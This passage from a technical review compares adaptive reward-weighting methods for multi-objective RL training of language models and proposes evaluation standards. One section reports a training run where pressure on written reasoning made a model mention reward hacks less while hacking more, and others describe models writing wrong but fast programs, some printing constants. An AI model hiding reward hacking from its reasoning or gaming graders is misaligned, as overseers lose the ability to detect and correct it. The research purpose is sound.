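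Gating removed most of the damage, but not all. Under TAG with the brevity reward, 39% of the 1.7B model's responses were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. Those responses received no reward, so the model probably learned to write briefly on problems where brevity was rewarded and then did the same on others. On two Llama models, TAG's accuracy with the brevity reward was 65.7% and 62.7%, well below the 76.6% that both reached with correctness alone. The Lagrangian method also stayed above 60% on both.

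The programming results were similar. With equal weights and a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds, the 1.7B model learned to write fast programs that were wrong, including some that printed a constant without reading the input. It solved 9.6% of problems in four attempts, compared with 32.5% when trained on correctness alone and 35.5% with TAG.

### A corrupted reward that looks unfinished

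A faulty grader can make a skill the model has already mastered look as if it needs more training. Suppose the maths assistant's brevity reward has a saturation of 0.95, and a bug then sets 30% of its scores to zero at random. The measured saturation drops to 0.665, so the apparent room for improvement grows from 0.05 to 0.335. With an exponent of 1, SA-MRPO would give the reward almost seven times its proper weight, even though the responses haven't become longer.

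Wang and colleagues tested this kind of fault on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained for correctness and brevity. They set the length reward to zero for a fixed 10% or 30% of possible responses, chosen by a hash (a number computed from the text). The table shows the change in correctness, in percentage points, from a run without corruption.

| Method | 10% corrupted | 30% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
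| GDPO (fixed weights) | −0.2 | −5.9 |
| DVAO | −0.2 | −10.2 |
| SAW | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | −0.1 | −2.7 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | +0.1 | −2.1 |

Training without corruption added 9.9 to 11.7 points to a starting score of about 21%, so DVAO lost nearly all its gain at the higher corruption rate. SAW and SA-MRPO lost less than fixed weights, although both should have given extra weight to the corrupted reward. Each corrupted result comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little.

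The correctness reward probably protected them. Correctness reached only about 32%, so it had even more room to improve than the corrupted length reward appeared to have. If every unaffected response earned the full length reward, the length reward would get about a third of the weight under SAW and under SA-MRPO with an exponent of 0.75, and about half under GDPO and DVAO. These shares don't explain why DVAO did so much worse than GDPO.

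The protection would disappear if the other reward were easy. If correctness were at 90%, SA-MRPO with an exponent of 1 should give a brevity reward at 0.95 a third of the weight. Corrupting 30% of the brevity scores would raise the brevity reward's share to 77%, so training would concentrate on noise.

This fault appears as a score that stays well below its maximum even though a direct measure, such as the number of tokens, shows that the model has met the goal. Grading the same responses twice wouldn't have exposed the fault in this experiment, because the hash gave each response the same result every time.

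The best remedy is to repair the grader. As a temporary measure, the developer can lower the reward's stated maximum to the level that good responses reach. In the example, a maximum of 0.7 would bring the measured saturation back to 0.95. This corrects the weight but not the comparisons within groups. With four responses per prompt and 30% corruption, about three quarters of groups would still contain both corrupted and unaffected scores. If the grader can't be repaired, it may be better to drop the reward.

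### A mastered skill that decays

Reducing the weight on a mastered reward frees training for harder ones, but it also removes some of the pressure that kept the reward high. Wang and colleagues give the condition under which an update starts to push a reward down. With $g_a$ for the gradient of reward $a$ and $\tilde w$ for the adjusted weights, the reward's initial rate of change is proportional to

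$$\tilde w_a \lVert g_a \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \ne a} \tilde w_k\, g_a \cdot g_k$$

The first term is the contribution from the reward's own gradient, and the second is the contribution from the other rewards' gradients. Suppose the format reward's gradient has length 1 and its dot product with the correctness gradient is −0.5. With both weights at 1, the sum is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so format compliance rises. If SA-MRPO lowers the weights to 0.05 for format and 0.60 for correctness, the sum is 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25, and format compliance begins to fall.

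SA-MRPO raises the format weight again as the format score falls, but the correction may come late. If the gradients and the weight on correctness stayed the same, the decline would stop only when the format weight reached 0.30, which means 70% compliance with an exponent of 1. A developer who needed 95% would by then be 25 points short.

In practice, stronger reweighting does leave the easier reward lower. When Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for correctness and brevity, they got these average rewards:

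| Method | Correctness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.966 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 |

These are final results, so the model may have learned to be brief and then forgotten, or it may just have stopped shortening its responses earlier. A developer can check the logs for a length reward that peaked and then fell as its weight dropped, which would be evidence that the model forgot.

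A minimum weight helps only if it is high enough. In the format example, a minimum of 0.10 would still give 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, while a minimum of 0.35 would give +0.05. But a high minimum brings back the excessive influence of rare failures that SA-MRPO was meant to reduce. If the developer knows the lowest acceptable score, a Lagrange multiplier is more direct.

### Automatic weights that override the developer's priorities

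A developer might give harmlessness three times the weight of brevity because harm matters more. SA-MRPO multiplies that preference by a factor that depends on progress:

$$\frac{\tilde w_{\text{harmless}}}{\tilde w_{\text{short}}} = \frac{3}{1} \times \left(\frac{1 - s_{\text{harmless}}}{1 - s_{\text{short}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

If harmlessness has a saturation of 0.95 and brevity 0.40, then with an exponent of 1 the weights are 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 and 1 × 0.60 = 0.60. This turns a 3-to-1 preference for harmlessness into a 4-to-1 preference for brevity. Any exponent above about 0.44 would reverse the original preference.

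The change affects which responses training encourages. Suppose a response is one standard deviation worse than its group on harmlessness. With the preset weights, it has to be more than three standard deviations better on brevity to get a positive advantage. After reweighting, just over a quarter of a standard deviation is enough.

Shifting weight to the unfinished objective is sensible if the 3:1 ratio only reflected how much effort each objective needed at the start. It is a mistake if the ratio reflected how much brevity would justify a loss of harmlessness, since that judgement doesn't change when the model improves. A reweighting rule can also fail in the other direction by raising the weight on harmlessness until the model over-refuses.

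A larger preset weight is a clumsy fix. The developer would have to start with a ratio of 36 to 1 to keep 3 to 1 at those saturations, so harmlessness would dominate early in training, when both rewards were equally far from their maximum. Preset weights had unpredictable effects in DRBO too.

A floor on the adjustment itself works better. If the factor $(1-s)^\gamma$ can't go below a minimum $m$, a preference of $R$ to 1 can't shrink below $mR$ to 1. With $m = 0.4$, the weights in the example become 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 for harmlessness and 0.6 for brevity, a ratio of 2 to 1. Any minimum above one third prevents a 3 to 1 preference from reversing. To catch the problem, the developer should log the adjusted weights next to the preset ones.

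### A penalty that changes what the model shows

A penalty may teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of stopping it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run, not part of any production model, put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions associated with it became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure made it mention them less. A developer who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that reward hacking was becoming rarer. It is safer not to apply such penalties to the reasoning and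 to count hacks by inspecting the solutions.

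## Judging whether reweighting helped

Counting hacks in a model's solutions is a useful check because the training didn't reward that count. A method that changes reward weights needs a similar check. Rewards usually rise during training whatever the weights, so reweighting helped only if the model ends up better than it would have with fixed weights.

### A test for a sceptical reader

Developers should compare a reweighting method against equal weights and against fixed weights tuned with as much effort as the method itself.

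1. Before training, choose the main measure and the lowest acceptable score on every other one.
2. Train six models with different fixed weights and six with different settings of the reweighting method. Pick the best of each on validation problems.
3. Train both winners again with five new random seeds each, and do the same for equal weights. Leave out the earlier runs, because the best of six is partly lucky.
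4. Report every objective at its peak and at the end, on test problems that played no part in the choices.
5. Score the final models on at least one measure that was not a training reward.

That makes 27 runs if each uses the same amount of compute. If they don't, the method that uses less compute per run should get more runs or more steps. When He and colleagues trained a 3B model, one run with the gradient rule of Lu and colleagues used almost as much compute as three with fixed weights.

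How much each method was tuned also matters. For their gradient rule, Lu and colleagues report searching over three learning rates, four learning-rate schedules and three strengths of the penalty on weight changes, but they tried only three settings of the fixed weights.

If the reweighting method performs better, two more controls help explain why. One fixes each weight at its average from the reweighted run. The other replays the weights recorded in a run with a different seed. If the replay does equally well, measuring the current run adds no benefit, and a preset schedule would be enough.

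### How many runs are enough

Changing the random seed can affect the result more than most of these methods do. Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on MATH-500 three times with equal weights, and the final accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points.

COVER's results on this model show the danger of relying on single runs. In a comparison of ten methods with one run each, COVER finished at 0.42, 0.04 below its peak, while the weighted sum finished 0.14 below its peak. In other experiments with three runs per method, COVER finished at 0.353, 0.157 below its peak, and the weighted sum finished at 0.359. The single runs lasted up to 560 steps and the repeated runs lasted 315, so chance may not explain the whole reversal.

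COVER's best setting, with an accuracy target of 0.40, finished 7.7 points above the weighted sum over three runs each. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is about −1 to +16 points, even before allowing for the three other targets Lu and Jiang tried on this model.

A rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed per method:

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $d$ is the true gain. This many runs gives about an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. If $s$ is 2 points, detecting a gain of 4 points takes about four runs per method, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 64.

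Testing one model on many benchmarks does not replace more training runs. SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but these comparisons come from only three pairs of training runs, each tested on five benchmarks. SA-MRPO had the higher average in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight if the methods were equally good. Wang and colleagues compared all four nonzero settings of the exponent with the same GDPO run, so if that run was unlucky, all four settings would look better than they are.

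The choice of which run to report can also affect the comparison. When Lu and colleagues used REINFORCE with a constant learning rate, runs with identical settings converged at very different speeds. They ran each method three times, baselines included, and reported the run that converged fastest. Applying this rule to every method is fairer than applying it to one, but it can still favour methods with more variable results, because the best of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Fast convergence doesn't guarantee a high final score, so the size of any bias here is unknown. The concern applies to the REINFORCE results for their hypervolume method, since the main tests of the gradient rule used a decaying learning rate.

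### Peaks, endpoints and outside measures

A short experiment can miss most of the accuracy lost by training on several rewards. Between steps 20 and 40, Lu and Jiang's accuracy-only runs averaged 0.51 and the runs with all three rewards averaged 0.47. By the end of training, the gap had grown from 0.04 to 0.18. Reporting both peak and final accuracy would show the size of that loss and that an earlier checkpoint was better.

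A measure from outside the training setup can lead to the opposite conclusion. When Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GDPO for correctness and brevity, correctness on problems from the training collection rose from 0.327 to 0.448, but average accuracy on four other maths benchmarks fell from 47.8% to 42.6%.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.0% | 22.2% |
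| AMC | 62.6% | 51.4% |
| MATH | 60.0% | 70.9% |
| Minerva | 18.4% | 25.7% |

The model got worse on AIME and AMC and better on MATH and Minerva. AIME has only 30 problems but counts for a quarter of the average. Without it, the average rises from 47.0% to 49.3%. Someone who mainly wants short answers to problems like those in MATH and Minerva could reasonably call this run a success, so the separate scores are more useful than either average.

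For qualities without a known right answer, the outside measure could be human ratings or a different grading model, but the summarisation test by He and colleagues had neither.

### Average, minimum or Pareto front

The same experiments by Wang and colleagues show that an average can rise while the weakest metric falls. The scores are for problems from the training collection.

| Training | Correctness | Length reward | Average | Minimum |
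|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.419 | 0.373 | 0.327 |
| GRPO | 0.296 | 0.973 | 0.635 | 0.296 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 0.723 | 0.448 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 | 0.731 | 0.476 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 | 0.720 | 0.540 |

GRPO raised the average by 0.26 but lowered correctness, which was already the lower score, by 0.03. The GRPO runs also had a format reward and a KL penalty, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the other algorithms. GDPO has a slightly higher average than SA-MRPO with γ = 1 but a clearly lower minimum. Neither beats the other on both rewards, so both are on the Pareto front of these results.

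The average is the right summary when the developer would accept the trade it implies, here one point of correctness for one point of the length reward. The minimum suits requirements that must all hold, provided that the scores have comparable scales. The scales were not comparable on the shopping tasks used to test DRBO, where Qwen2.5-1.5B with equal weights scored 3.62 on extraction, measured by word overlap, and 62.45 on multiple choice, measured by accuracy. DRBO's inverse rule raised the average over all eight metrics by 0.59, while extraction fell to 3.45. When scales differ this much, the largest loss relative to the baseline, which was 2.8 points on named entities, is more informative than the raw minimum.

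The Pareto front is the best thing to report when the developer hasn't settled on a trade-off or when users want different ones. It should appear as a plot or a list of results, because averaging over the front can be misleading. Suppose a method finds two models that score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) on two objectives, an average of 0.6 on each. If it also finds a third model at (0.55, 0.55), the developer gains an option that neither of the others beats on both objectives, but both averages fall to 0.58. Lu and colleagues report averages of this kind in their main tables and caution that a better average doesn't guarantee a better front.

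### The case for fixed weights

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, debated whether reweighting helps before the question arose for language models. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that simply adding the tasks' losses matched or beat more elaborate methods once the network had standard regularisation and stabilisation. It suggested that many of the elaborate methods work partly as regularisers. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that the specialised methods gave no improvement over properly tuned fixed weights in its language and vision experiments.

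The same objection applies to rewards. An adaptive method may win only because it ends up with better weights than the equal ones it started from, and a developer could have found those weights by trying a few fixed settings. Some of Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. One of their fixed settings, in a run with a different learning-rate schedule, almost exactly matched the gradient rule under GRPO.

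Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical reply in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They proved that when a linear network is too small to fit all its tasks, fixed weights generally can't reach the whole Pareto front and tend to miss balanced trade-offs. So tuning fixed weights can't always produce the desired trade-off, but the proof doesn't show that any particular adaptive method reaches the points they miss.

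A better reply, to my mind the best available for language models, concerns timing.

Supervised training data keep supplying examples of every task, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own examples. Once it stops writing long solutions, the correctness reward may have almost nothing left to reinforce. Reward weights that suit the end of training could therefore do lasting harm if used from the start. Kurin and colleagues included reinforcement learning in their experiments, but with simulated robots.

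An adaptive method can also help by reducing the number of training runs. With three rewards and steps of 0.1, there are 36 ways to set the weights so that each is at least 0.1. With five rewards there are 126. An adaptive method that only matched the best of these settings would still be valuable if it did so in one run. But it has to work without much tuning of its own, and COVER's best target differed between models.

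Recent tests on language models give the objection some support. In Lu and Jiang's repeated runs on MATH-500, final accuracy was 0.359 with equal weights, 0.361 with Lu and colleagues' gradient rule and 0.353 with COVER. On IFEval, most of the fixed unequal weights they tried improved one objective but worsened another. COVER and the gradient rule both gave final results close to those from equal weights.

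The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Wang and colleagues' repeated runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. SAW's average benchmark accuracy was 4.8 points above GDPO's and SA-MRPO's was 7.3 points above, more than variation between seeds would easily explain. The comparison lacks GDPO runs with lower fixed weights on brevity, which might have produced the same longer and more accurate responses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on a similar model, cutting the brevity weight to a quarter raised AIME accuracy by only 1.6 points, so tuning it might not have closed the gap.

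### How the main studies compare

The table covers seven methods that adjust the rewards during training. The last column gives each method's average lead over fixed weights in percentage points, calculated from the main comparisons in its study. The lead is in overall score for DRBO and in accuracy for the others.

| Method | Study | Model sizes | Training runs per setting | Fixed-weight baseline | Lead |
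|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRBO, inverse rule | Chen and colleagues | 1B–8B | Apparently one | Equal weights | +1.3 |
| SAW | He and colleagues | 1.5B–3B | No repeats reported | Equal weights | +0.6 |
| SA-MRPO | Wang and colleagues | 3B–7B | One in the main tables, two or three in a side comparison | GDPO | +1.4 |
| DVAO | Jiang and colleagues | 3B–8B | No repeats reported | Weighted sum | +3.7 |
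| COVER | Lu and Jiang | 1.5B–8B | Three for some results, one for others | Equal weights, plus unequal ones on IFEval | −0.6 |
| Gradient rule | Lu and colleagues | 7B–8B | No repeats reported | Three settings | +1.6 |
| Hypervolume method | Lu and colleagues | 7B–8B | Fastest of three with REINFORCE, otherwise no repeats reported | Three settings | +0.6 |

We can't rank the methods by these leads, because the tasks differ and a single figure leaves out the other objectives. For instance, the gradient rule's main benefit was shorter responses.

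Several of the figures are also fragile. DRBO's lead falls from 1.3 to 0.5 points without its best result, Llama-3-8B on the shopping tasks. The gradient rule's lead over equal weights shrinks to 0.9 points when the baseline is instead the most accurate of the three fixed settings for each algorithm. COVER's figure comes from the three-run comparison on MATH-500 and would be +7.7 with the best target. DVAO has the largest lead, but it scored below GDPO when Wang and colleagues tested it.

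None of the seven has passed the full test described above. Lu and Jiang came closest. They repeated runs, reported peak and final scores, and included some unequal fixed weights. Runs are easiest to repeat on small models, and He and Maghsudi used their eight seeds for PAMA on GPT-2.

### What small models can't settle

The models in the table have at most 8 billion parameters, and the results show no trend that a developer could extend to frontier models. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, model family mattered more than size. A much larger model might have enough capacity to satisfy every reward, in which case reweighting would help little. It might also be better at finding and exploiting the easiest reward.

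The training also differs. Most of these experiments used two or three rewards, and several capped responses at between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. Lu and Jiang avoided using language models as graders because grading errors would add noise, but a developer who wants helpful or well-judged answers can't easily do without such graders. Training an agent to work for hours, with a dozen imperfect graders scoring it, could cause problems that never arise in a short maths run.

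The published results in the table therefore can't show whether reweighting would help a frontier model, or by how much. They also can't show whether weights tuned on a small model would suit a large one, which matters because few developers could afford dozens of full-scale runs to retune them. Companies that train frontier models may have tested this privately.
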